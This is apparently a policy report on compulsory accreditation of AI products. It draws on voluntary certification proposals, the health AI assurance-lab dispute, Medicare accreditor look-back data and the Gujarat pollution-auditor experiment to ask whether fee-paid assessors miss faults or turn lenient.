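An accredited-only rule would ban the use of any product that a licensed private body had not examined and accredited. Regulatory markets would make organisations pay for outside oversight, but would not ban unassessed products. The registry would ban the use of unregistered products, but registration would involve no assessment. The case for an accredited-only rule therefore draws on both proposals but goes further than either.

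### Rewarding assessment without requiring it

Supporters of voluntary schemes accept much of the argument about buyers' ignorance but think it is too early for compulsion. The best-known campaigner for this approach is Fathom, a non-profit that, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, sponsored the state's SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it".

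Legal protection was originally the main inducement to seek certification. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, SB 813 would have given certified developers certain protections under state law, according to his office. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes the protection as an affirmative defence against civil lawsuits for AI-related harm. A defendant who proves an affirmative defence can escape liability even if the claimant's account of the harm is correct. The think tank welcomed the bill as an attempt to reward cooperation instead of leaving AI accountability to litigation.

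The idea also attracted researchers who worry about extreme risks. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* reports that deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter calling an early version of the bill the "most responsive, well-designed model yet".

The argument for waiting is mainly that assessment methods are immature. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit of a frontier developer could provide. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels. If a law required accreditation now, assessors would have to pass systems on fairly weak evidence or reject many of them.

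A legal requirement could also entrench poor methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites Hadfield and Clark as a main inspiration, proposes that private bodies compete, partly so that they can experiment with different ways of governing AI.

Voluntary standards can change quickly. The Consumer Technology Association, a US trade body, told Fierce Healthcare that it tightened its standard for step counters soon after the industry complained that the test was too easy. But step counters are simple devices, and companies may be less keen to ask for a harder test when failing it could mean losing a major product.

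Moreira Tomei and colleagues look beyond the courts for incentives. They discuss insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence, all of which can make an unsafe product more expensive to sell or use. An insurer, for example, can charge a company less if it uses a system that has passed an audit. They express a buyer's view of an AI investment with a standard formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

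RAV is the risk-adjusted value of the investment, and E(X) is the average return the buyer expects. The standard deviation σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects an AI system to earn it $1 million, with a standard deviation of $600,000, and λ is 1. The system is then worth $400,000 to the bank. If an outside assessment halved the standard deviation to $300,000, the value would rise to $700,000 with no change in the expected return. The bank should be willing to pay up to $300,000 more for the assessed system, so the developer would have a reason to seek assessment even if no law required it.

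The formula also shows a limit to the incentive. E(X) covers the buyer's own returns and, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues note, leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects qualified applicants, the applicants bear most of the harm. The employer has little financial reason to pay for an assessment that would reveal the problem, unless it expects a lawsuit or a fine. Moreira Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone may not protect society adequately and present market incentives as an addition to regulation.

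Voluntary assessment can also leave the developer in control. Kalkar and colleagues report that frontier companies largely decide which outsiders test their systems, what they test and what they may publish, and that some evaluators have had limited access and very little time. A scheme that depends on developers opting in has limited power to secure better terms.

California has adopted Fathom's approach without most of the reward it originally offered developers. The signed law, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes as a "voluntary flexible framework", gives developers neither a certificate nor an affirmative defence. It will be a poor test of whether strong legal incentives would persuade developers to seek assessment.

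### Giving public bodies the most sensitive work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should not leave the most safety-critical tests to private firms. The paper draws on nine regimes for auditing high-risk industries. It divides the work between public and private bodies according to how dangerous the system is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to check the developer's claims.

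They would have public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially "white-box" and "grey-box" tests, which give the evaluator full or partial access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators could handle most "black-box" tests, which show only how the system responds to inputs. Private firms could also audit security and corporate governance, since other industries have long used such audits. Public authorities would oversee this private work.

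*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives examples of how Stein and colleagues would apply these principles. Private auditors would run standardised benchmark tests, where the risk is low and there are many systems to examine. Public auditors with security clearances would test for critical risks. By the same reasoning, private assessors would examine most products a hospital or employer buys, because there are too many for a government to test and few involve state secrets.

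Brundage and colleagues would use private auditors even for the most advanced developers. They doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, capacity and agility to do the job. But the oversight body they propose, an "auditor of auditors", would need final government approval for its standards.

Brundage and colleagues also propose several protections against weak audits. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people who moved between an auditor and an AI company would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the auditors' work. The oversight body's role would resemble that of CMS in Medicare.

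The main proposals in both papers would place no duty on ordinary deployers. They are still relevant to an accredited-only rule, because such a rule would force deployers to rely on the assessors. If private assessors cannot examine dangerous systems properly, requiring their approval could give buyers false confidence.

The obvious difficulty is public capacity. Third Way reports that CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, has a budget of $15 million, which the think tank considers too small for reliable and systematic assessment. It also describes what can happen without a settled procedure. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for all customers worldwide at once. The directive came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not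 taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. According to Third Way, nobody had systematically established that Fable 5 was riskier than other models.

China's standards for generative AI show that a public authority can at least write specific tests. Hadfield and Clark describe one standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Hadfield and Clark say the standards' effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown. They want a private market to invent new testing methods because they doubt that public employees have the incentives or support to do so.

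### Leaving the choice to deployers

Opponents of requiring accreditation argue that passing an outside assessment tells a deployer too little about a system to justify restricting what it may buy. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) notes that an algorithm trained on patients in Boston may not work for patients in Santa Fe. Robert Califf, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said hospitals need to validate AI "in the situation in which it's being used". Califf also spoke in favour of outside testing laboratories, but his remark suggests that national accreditation could not replace a hospital's own checks.

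Deployers already have legal reasons to be careful. Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, told Gizmodo (*Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*) that the doctor and the health system, not the vendor, are ultimately liable when they use a model. Kalkar and colleagues, who support independent verification for high-risk uses, accept that a developer's internal testing or compliance with existing sector rules can sometimes be enough.

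Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such laws would regulate AI companies without requiring deployers to get approval for the products they choose.

Many critics worry most about competition. In an open letter reported by Axios (2023), the AI Healthcare Working Group said that proposed federal rules would benefit large incumbents at the expense of start-ups. The group's founders were Joe Grogan, a domestic policy director in the first Trump administration, and Naomi Lopez of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank. They did not reject all regulation, but wanted any new rules to be "narrowly tailored" and to promote competition as well as patient safety.

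Mello (2025), of Stanford University, told a House committee that low uptake was a larger problem for AI in US health care than regulation. Mello attributed the low uptake partly to health-care organisations' distrust of the products, and wanted policy to ensure that developers and users of AI assess, disclose and reduce its risks. Such duties could make a hospital test its AI carefully without limiting the hospital to an approved list.

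Relying on deployers to oversee AI is a problem because many of them cannot do it. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*) that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee only a handful of models. A small clinic could not afford that. Faced with liability, it may avoid AI altogether, or buy a product from a well-known company and hope that it works.

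### The dispute over health-care assurance laboratories

The argument over incumbents became public when the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) tried to build a national testing network. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, proposed the network, noting that the United States had no publicly available national mechanism for evaluating health-care AI objectively. Independent laboratories would test products for accuracy, bias and performance in different groups of patients, and hospitals could consult the results before buying.

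CHAI's supporters thought this would particularly help smaller hospitals. John Halamka and Paul Cerrato argued in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* that if every provider had to run its own laboratory, those without the resources of a large academic medical centre would be at a disadvantage. They also thought it ethically undesirable for large AI developers to run commercial laboratories. CHAI said it planned to certify laboratories against ISO 17025, an international standard for testing bodies, and that its draft rules required them to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

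Critics saw a conflict of interest in CHAI because its founding partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as large hospitals, some of which develop their own AI. Grogan and Lopez (2024) asked the Justice Department to examine the plan for anti-competitive effects and warned against giving authority to "would-be competitors". Later that year four House Republicans objected to "fee-based assurance labs" made up of competing companies (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*). Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused big companies of trying to seize the market in the name of safety. Her firm invests in technology start-ups, so it also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

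In October 2025 the Trump administration adopted this criticism. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health and human services, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused the Biden administration of "regulatory outsourcing" in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wanted companies to develop and deploy health-care AI without approval from "a narrow, powerful group of insiders". O'Neill accepted that CHAI had no legal power, but had heard that start-ups felt they needed to join it. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned of a "regulatory cartel".

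Anderson replied in a letter to members that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. He told Gizmodo that about 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were start-ups, which joined to understand their customers. He also said that each company had only one seat in a working group. The tests were voluntary. But Gizmodo found that the founding partners, including the three technology giants, had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors on governance.

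By then CHAI had abandoned the laboratory network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that it did so near the start of 2025, after a series of conversations with health systems. CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to want tests before purchase, but found them more interested in monitoring products already in use. At a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations had still been discussing who the laboratories' main customers would be and who would pay.

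CHAI certified one testing service in 2025. The service could measure a model's performance on nationally representative data but, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, could not check how the model would work at a particular hospital. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the administration's attack, but Anderson said no health-care providers had left.

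CHAI's network never operated, so the episode does not show whether incumbents would have used the laboratories to exclude start-ups. The charge was fairly weak against CHAI's scheme, since a hospital could ignore the tests. It would be much stronger against an accredited-only rule, under which a failed or delayed assessment would keep a start-up out of the market. Banning financial ties between an assessor and the company it assesses would not solve this problem, because start-ups fear an assessor with ties to their competitors. The approving authority would have to check for those ties too.

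Some critics of the laboratories may have objected more to CHAI's membership than to private assessment. Representative Jay Obernolte signed the 2024 letter against the laboratories, but in June 2026 he co-wrote the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would rely on private assessors.

### Six questions that evidence could help to settle

Part of this disagreement concerns values, such as how much innovation a society should give up for greater safety. But the four positions also make different assumptions about how assessors, companies and buyers behave. Six factual questions matter most:

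1. **Do accreditors miss serious faults?** Compulsory private accreditation would protect deployers only if assessors found most of the faults that matter. If they often miss them, there is a stronger case for public assessment or much closer supervision.

2. **Does payment by the inspected party make inspectors lenient?** Hadfield and Clark expect licensing to stop private regulators from competing on leniency. Their scheme would be in trouble if assessors went easy on paying clients despite the risk of losing a licence.

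3. **Do accredited organisations get better results?** An assessor might find every breach of a standard and still do little for patients or customers if the standard measured the wrong things.

4. **What happens when buyers can use only certified products?** Supporters of a mandate expect it to create demand for good assessment. Opponents expect higher costs, fewer products and a market that favours incumbents.

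5. **Can a certificate describe an AI system that keeps changing?** Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Frequent updates could leave deployers with a choice between an outdated certificate and a long wait for a new one.

6. **Who answers when an accredited system fails?** Legal protection may persuade developers to seek assessment, but it could leave an injured person with nobody to sue. Those who prefer to rely on liability need the courts to be able to hold someone responsible.

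## Do accreditors miss serious faults?

Evidence from Medicare suggests that accreditors often miss serious faults. Between October 2016 and March 2020, state inspectors carried out 341 inspections of hospitals that a private accreditor had just surveyed. They found at least one serious deficiency in 171 of these inspections, and in 153 of those the accreditor had missed at least one. These totals combine annual figures from CMS's *FY 2020 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2021) and *FY 2021 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2023). Accreditors dispute what such figures show, and CMS has decided to stop collecting them.

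### How the second inspections worked

CMS called these inspections look-back surveys. Each month it drew a sample from the accreditors' schedules and asked state agencies to inspect the same facilities again. The state team had to finish a full inspection within 60 days of the accreditor's visit and did not know what the accreditor had found.

CMS staff then compared the two sets of findings. They counted a miss when the state cited a condition-level deficiency, the accreditor had cited nothing comparable, and it was reasonable to conclude that the problem had existed during the accreditor's visit. From these comparisons CMS calculated a disparity rate for each type of facility:

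disparity rate = second inspections with at least one missed serious deficiency ÷ all second inspections

The table gives the rates for fiscal 2019, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019.

| Type of facility | Deemed facilities | Second inspections | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3,332 | 99 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 466 | 20 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and mostly rural) | 449 | 13 | 46% |
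| Ambulatory surgical centres | 1,803 | 67 | 34% |
| Hospices | 2,458 | 32 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 4,034 | 84 | 8% |

These are the latest rates in the 2026 rule, because CMS suspended look-back surveys during the pandemic and never resumed them. CMS's 2023 report adds the five months before the suspension on 4 March 2020. In that period accreditors missed a serious deficiency in 18 of 40 hospitals, or 45 percent. CMS attributes many of the higher rates that year to smaller samples, but this explanation is weak because a small sample makes a rate less certain, not systematically higher.

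### What the disparity rate measures

It is easy to mistake the disparity rate for the share of faulty hospitals that accreditors failed to catch. That share is much higher, because the disparity rate also counts hospitals in which the state found nothing seriously wrong. In fiscal 2019 the state found a serious deficiency in 48 of the 99 hospitals, and in 42 of the 48 the accreditor had missed at least one:

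disparity rate = 42 ÷ 99 = 42%

miss rate among faulty hospitals = 42 ÷ 48 = 88%

The disparity rate is the miss rate multiplied by the share of hospitals that the state found faulty (48 ÷ 99, or 48 percent). It can therefore fall when hospitals improve, even if accreditors get no better at finding faults.

Disparity rates can be misleading. Where states found serious deficiencies, accreditors missed something as often in home health agencies as in hospitals, even though the disparity rate was 8 percent for the agencies and 42 percent for the hospitals. CMS reports that states found serious deficiencies in only 8 of the 84 agencies, and a disparity rate of 8 percent implies that accreditors missed something in 7 of those 8. Home health agencies had fewer serious deficiencies to miss, mainly because they work in patients' homes and so have no Medicare condition on building safety.

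GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by the audit office that works for Congress, criticised the disparity rate because it depends on how many hospitals are faulty as well as on the share of those the accreditor misses. At the time, a rate of 20 percent or more could trigger a review of an accreditor's authority. GAO gave the example of an accreditor that caught 30 percent of faulty hospitals. If 100 of 200 hospitals were faulty, its disparity rate would be 35 percent and CMS would investigate. If only 50 were faulty, its rate would be almost 18 percent and it would pass. An accreditor that missed all 14 faulty hospitals in a sample of 79 would also pass, with a rate of about 18 percent. A CMS official told GAO that the threshold had no empirical basis and reflected what the agency thought Congress would accept.

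The small sample also makes these rates imprecise. If the 99 hospitals were a simple random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 33 to 52 percent for the disparity rate, and from about 75 to 94 percent for the miss rate among the 48 faulty hospitals. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, since GAO found that in the early 2000s a hospital's chance of selection depended on its state and on the month of the accreditor's visit. The figures for psychiatric and critical access hospitals come from too few inspections to show much about whether those accreditors did better or worse than others.

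### GAO's two ways of counting

GAO examined second inspections of 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, carried out in fiscal 2000 to 2002. It counted both hospitals and individual deficiencies:

| What GAO counted | Found by the state | Missed by the Joint Commission | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a serious deficiency | 157 | 123 | 78% |
| Serious deficiencies | 241 | 167 | 69% |
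| of which, physical environment | 107 | 87 | 81% |
| of which, quality of care | 134 | 80 | 60% |

The Joint Commission missed more than three-quarters of the faulty hospitals in the same sample, but CMS's method gave a disparity rate of 25 percent (123 of 500). A reader who saw only that rate might have thought that the Joint Commission caught most faulty hospitals.

Physical environment covers the building, including fire safety. At an Alabama hospital, the Joint Commission did not report that several exits lacked emergency lighting, or that the fire alarm, extinguishers and sprinklers had not had their required annual inspections. The missed problems with care could be just as serious. At a Texas hospital, state surveyors found that staff were not preparing and giving drugs as the law required and that some nurses lacked proper supervision.

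The Joint Commission's method helps explain why it missed so many building faults. Since 1995 it had let hospitals assess their own compliance with the fire safety code and write plans to correct any problems. If a hospital was following an approved plan, surveyors did not record the problems it had not yet fixed. State agencies generally inspected fire safety separately. CMS urged the Joint Commission to require that qualified people, such as fire marshals or architects, do the self-assessments, but the Commission thought its more general requirement was enough. An AI assessor that relied on a developer's own test results could have a similar weakness.

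In its defence, the Joint Commission emphasised that the hospitals had met 98 percent of the requirements that state surveyors checked. That figure is correct, since the surveyors found 241 deficiencies in about 11,000 checks, but it mostly measures how well the hospitals complied. An accreditor that passed every hospital without visiting any would also have agreed with the state on 98 percent of the checks. An accreditor should be judged on whether it finds the other 2 percent, and a single serious deficiency can endanger patients.

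Accreditors do not seem to have become better at finding faults. The miss rate among faulty hospitals was 78 percent in GAO's earlier sample and 89 percent in the 2016–2020 inspections. The comparison is rough because the later figure covers every hospital accreditor and the earlier one only the Joint Commission. The Joint Commission had planned to make all its visits unannounced from 2006 and expected to find more deficiencies as a result, but the later figure shows no sign of a large improvement.

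### The accreditors' objections

Accreditors object that a hospital can change between two visits, since staff leave, equipment breaks, and the hospital may behave differently once an inspection is over. CMS tried to allow for this by excluding problems that might have arisen after the accreditor's visit. According to GAO, pairs of experts, such as nurses for findings on care and engineers for findings on buildings, judged whether the two inspections matched. CMS also let the Joint Commission dispute the results and offer further evidence. However, the experts had no written protocol, so much depended on their judgment. The objection is weakest for building faults, such as a lack of emergency lighting, because these do not usually develop within 60 days. Building faults made up about half of the deficiencies that the Joint Commission missed.

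Repairs are a bigger problem for the miss rate. The Joint Commission complained that GAO gave it no credit for faults it had found and the hospital had fixed before the state arrived. Suppose 100 hospitals have a serious fault and the accreditor catches 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 make repairs in time, the state will find only 60 faulty hospitals, and the accreditor will have missed 50 of the 60. Its apparent miss rate will be 83 percent, although it missed only half of the original 100.

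The 88 percent miss rate for 2019 may therefore be too high, perhaps by a wide margin. But repairs do not distort the disparity rate in the same way. In the invented example, it is 25 percent (50 of 200) whether or not the other hospitals make repairs. The most reliable reading of the 2019 figures is that the state judged about two in five hospitals to have a serious deficiency that a recent accreditation visit had not identified.

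Accreditors can also object that one missed deficiency counts against the whole inspection. An accreditor that found three serious problems and missed a fourth would affect the disparity rate as much as one that found none. But when GAO counted individual deficiencies, the share missed fell only from 78 to 69 percent, so the method of counting explains only a small part of the result.

The objection that inspectors differ is harder to answer. The Joint Commission attributed some of the disparity to bias and to how state surveyors interpreted the Medicare conditions. State surveyors' own failure to find some faults does not excuse the accreditor. Even if a state team finds only half of a hospital's serious faults, a good accreditor should have reported most of that half. The accreditor has a better excuse if the state cites problems that do not exist or treats minor ones as serious.

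GAO's figures suggest that states applied different standards. Surveyors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their second inspections, while those in Florida and New York found them in less than 10 percent and those in Louisiana found none. Each of these states carried out at least 15 inspections. Hospitals may be worse in some states than in others, but probably not by that much. Because Louisiana's surveyors found no serious deficiencies, their inspections could not have shown that an accreditor had missed any, however badly it inspected. Commenters on the 2026 rule also complained of inconsistency between states, and CMS replied that it was committed to reducing it.

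These figures compare different hospitals in different states, so they do not show how often two state teams would agree about the same hospital. A fair test of the objection requires knowing that. The accreditors' record would look fairly ordinary if a second state team also missed 60 percent of what the first had found, but very poor if it missed only 20 percent.

Some of the disagreement may be about severity. Under the regulation, a miss means that the accreditor cited no comparable condition-level deficiency, so an accreditor could notice a problem, grade it as standard-level and still be counted as having missed it. But CMS told Congress that it compared the state's serious findings with all the deficiencies the accreditor had cited, of any grade. It is unclear how many of the misses were disputes about grading.

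CMS reasonably cautions that a high disparity rate does not necessarily mean that an accreditor performed badly. But even if half of the 42 misses in 2019 were due to overly strict state surveyors, about one in five hospitals would still have had a serious fault that the accreditor had not reported.

### What CMS saw when it watched accreditors

Second inspections can show that an accreditor missed something, but not why. CMS learned more about the causes by sending observers on the accreditors' own inspections. Between June 2018 and August 2019, state inspectors accompanied accreditors on 30 inspections in 17 states. CMS also observed inspections while reviewing 22 applications from accreditors between 2017 and 2021.

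Some accreditors used checklists that recorded only whether a hospital had something, such as a policy. State surveyors are supposed to investigate how the policy works in practice. CMS thought a yes-or-no approach could miss subtle problems that ran through a whole facility. Some of the accreditors' surveyors also accepted a verbal assurance that the facility complied, without checking documents or watching staff at work.

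Time limits made this worse. Some accreditors allotted a fixed period to each part of the survey and moved on even when they had found something that needed more investigation. One allowed two days for any critical access hospital, regardless of its size or number of outside clinics. Surveyors also spent time on daily briefings and frequent discussions with the hospital's managers, which left less time for observing care and interviewing staff.

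In its review of the 22 applications, CMS found that nine accreditors had not examined enough records. In three cases the surveyors did not watch staff give medication, treat wounds or provide similar care. One team checked the personnel files of a practical nurse and a phlebotomist, who draws blood, but not those of any registered nurses or pharmacists. Another found that nurses were not properly documenting who had handled narcotics, but did not read the pharmacy's policies or interview its staff. Some surveyors interviewed patients where others could overhear, which may have discouraged the patients from speaking honestly.

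These examples come from a limited number of visits, so they do not show how common each practice was. But they make the high disparity rates more plausible. A surveyor who accepts verbal assurances and has no time to follow up a lead will probably miss faults that a more thorough inspector would find. An AI assessor could make the same mistakes, for example by confirming that a developer has a testing policy without running any tests.

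### From second inspections to direct observation

CMS turned the observed surveys into a new measure, the process disparity rate. An observer counts how many Medicare conditions the accreditor should have examined and how many it did examine:

process disparity rate = (expected − observed) ÷ expected

The rate is the share of conditions that an accreditor should have examined but did not, so an accreditor that examined 75 of 100 would have a rate of 25 percent. In preliminary results from the pilot, the rate averaged 10 percent for hospitals (11 surveys), 19 percent for surgical centres (8 surveys), 7 percent for psychiatric hospitals (3 surveys) and 1 percent for home health agencies (3 surveys). CMS warned against drawing broad conclusions from such small samples.

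The hospitals' 10 percent and the earlier 42 percent measure different things, so the lower rate does not show an improvement. An accreditor that examines every condition has a process disparity rate of zero even if it finds none of the faults. In CMS's data from fiscal 2018, observers had no concerns about how accreditors inspected several conditions, including emergency services, medical staff and radiology, but the accreditors' findings still did not match the state's. For the physical environment, observers did have concerns about the inspections, but the findings matched.

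In February 2024, CMS proposed to use both direct observation and look-back surveys, which inspect a hospital a second time. The final rule of June 2026 keeps only direct observation and removes look-back surveys from the regulations, effective June 2027. Most of the ten comments on the subject had urged CMS to phase out or abandon look-back surveys. CMS agreed that they were a burden, since a hospital could face two full surveys within 60 days. It also accepted that they did not provide a one-to-one comparison, and concluded that watching a survey gives a more accurate picture of how well an accreditor works. Observers can also raise problems during the survey.

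Surveyors may work harder when someone is watching, a weakness of direct observation that second inspections do not share. GAO found in 1999 that state nursing-home surveyors may be more attentive in front of federal observers. CMS worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed surveys, but says the pilot resolved this concern because the same surveyors seldom reappeared. That is some evidence against hand-picking, but it does not show whether surveyors were more careful than usual while being observed.

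Accreditors may also know in advance which surveys CMS will observe. During the pilot, CMS told them, partly so that both teams could enter the facility together. The new rule requires observed surveys to be unannounced to the accreditor as well as the facility, but CMS has not solved the scheduling problems and says it may have to use discretion in enforcing this requirement. One accreditor also complained that observers had marked it down for methods they personally disliked, without pointing to any CMS requirement. Accreditors can ask CMS to reconsider such ratings.

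Under the new system, CMS will no longer be able to estimate how many recently accredited hospitals have serious faults that their accreditor missed, or tell whether the other reforms in the 2026 rule, such as compulsory training for accreditors' surveyors, have reduced that number. State surveyors will still investigate complaints, but facilities that attract complaints are not a representative sample. The loss is considerable, because CMS needed second inspections to discover the "excessive frequency of disparate findings" that it cites in the same rule as a reason for stricter oversight.

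The loss also matters for AI proposals, such as Hadfield and Clark's, that rely on competition between licensed private assessors. To revoke a licence fairly, the government would need to know what each assessor had missed, as well as which steps it had followed.

### A blind second test for AI assessors

An authority that approved AI assessors could run a better second test than Medicare's. It would choose at random from the systems each assessor had recently examined, including some that had failed, without warning the assessor. A second team would then test them against the same public standard, with the same access and without knowing the first result.

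The second team should test an exact copy of what the assessor examined, including the model, its instructions, its filters and its connections to other software. Developers would have to keep that copy unaltered until the second test was over, which cannot be done with a hospital. This would largely remove the accreditors' objection that conditions change between visits. The authority would still have to inspect on site for faults that arise only in a particular workplace, such as staff ignoring the system's warnings.

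Before the tests begin, the authority should write down what counts as a serious fault and when two findings match. It should also have two of its own teams test some of the same systems, to show how often competent testers disagree, which the Medicare figures cannot show. The authority should then publish the number of systems tested, the number with serious faults and the number of faults each assessor missed, so that readers could see a high miss rate even if the disparity rate was low.

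The main difficulty would be the number of systems the authority had to retest. To estimate an assessor's miss rate to within about 10 percentage points, it might need results from roughly 100 faulty systems. To find that many, it would have to retest about 200 systems if half of all systems were faulty, or about 1,000 if only one in ten were, and 1,000 might be more than the assessor had examined.

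Planting faults would be a cheaper way to start. The authority could commission a system with a known defect, such as a hiring tool that marks down applicants over 50, and have a cooperating company submit it for accreditation in the normal way. About 100 submissions would give the same precision, because every system would be faulty. This would also avoid disputes about whether the fault was real. But an assessor might do well on planted faults and still miss faults that nobody thought to plant, so the authority would need some random retests as well.

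## Does payment by the inspected party make inspectors lenient?

Payment by the inspected party probably makes inspectors lenient, at least when nobody checks their work. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. When researchers changed how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked, false reports fell by about 80 percent.

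Medicare's accreditors also depend on fees from the facilities they inspect. This could explain why they miss some serious faults, but so could checklists and tight timetables.

### How a fee can lead to leniency

The incentive to be lenient depends on four conditions: the assessed party chooses the assessor, pays it, can switch to another next time, and would prefer a pass to an accurate report. An assessor that fails a client may then lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe.

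Making accreditation compulsory could make developers more likely to shop for lenient assessors. A company that buys a voluntary certificate to impress its customers has some reason to choose a strict assessor, because it gains little if the customers know that anyone can get the certificate. Under an accredited-only rule, a pass from any approved assessor would let the developer sell its product, so a lenient assessor's pass would be worth as much as a strict one's unless the approving authority caught the lenient assessor.

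An assessor that also sells advice to the organisations it inspects has another conflict of interest. It might overlook faults to make its advice seem effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice. Individual inspectors can also have personal ties to an organisation, such as a second job there, shares in it or a relative on its staff. Rules against consulting and personal ties do not remove fee dependence, because they do not change who pays for the inspection.

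### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Under the rules, audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports, but it thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

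Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the area, cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this type of audit, randomly placed about half under a new system, and left the rest under the old one.

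| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team re-measured a random 20 percent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

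The second team came from engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits. It arrived unannounced, typically about 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent teams to some factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. They could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the factories emitted.

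Under the old system, many of the reports were false. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the second team found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of factories at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, whereas the second team found 19 percent in that range. A reading just under the limit lets the factory pass and attracts less suspicion than a very low one.

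Across all pollutants, the second team found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, while auditors reported about 85 percent. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39 percent of factories just under the limit for particles, compared with 14 percent in the second team's measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm reported more violations at factories under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore cannot be due to more honest or more competent firms joining the new system. The firms also had the skill to measure pollution correctly.

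About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

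The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when a factory was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was up to 1.5 times over the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

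### How much of the effect was due to the fee

The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending payment by the factory. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another:

- **Central payment without assignment** would still let factories shop for a lenient auditor.
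- **Checks without assignment** would give auditors only a weak reason to be honest, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients.
- **Higher pay without checks** would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings, or return some of it to the factory.

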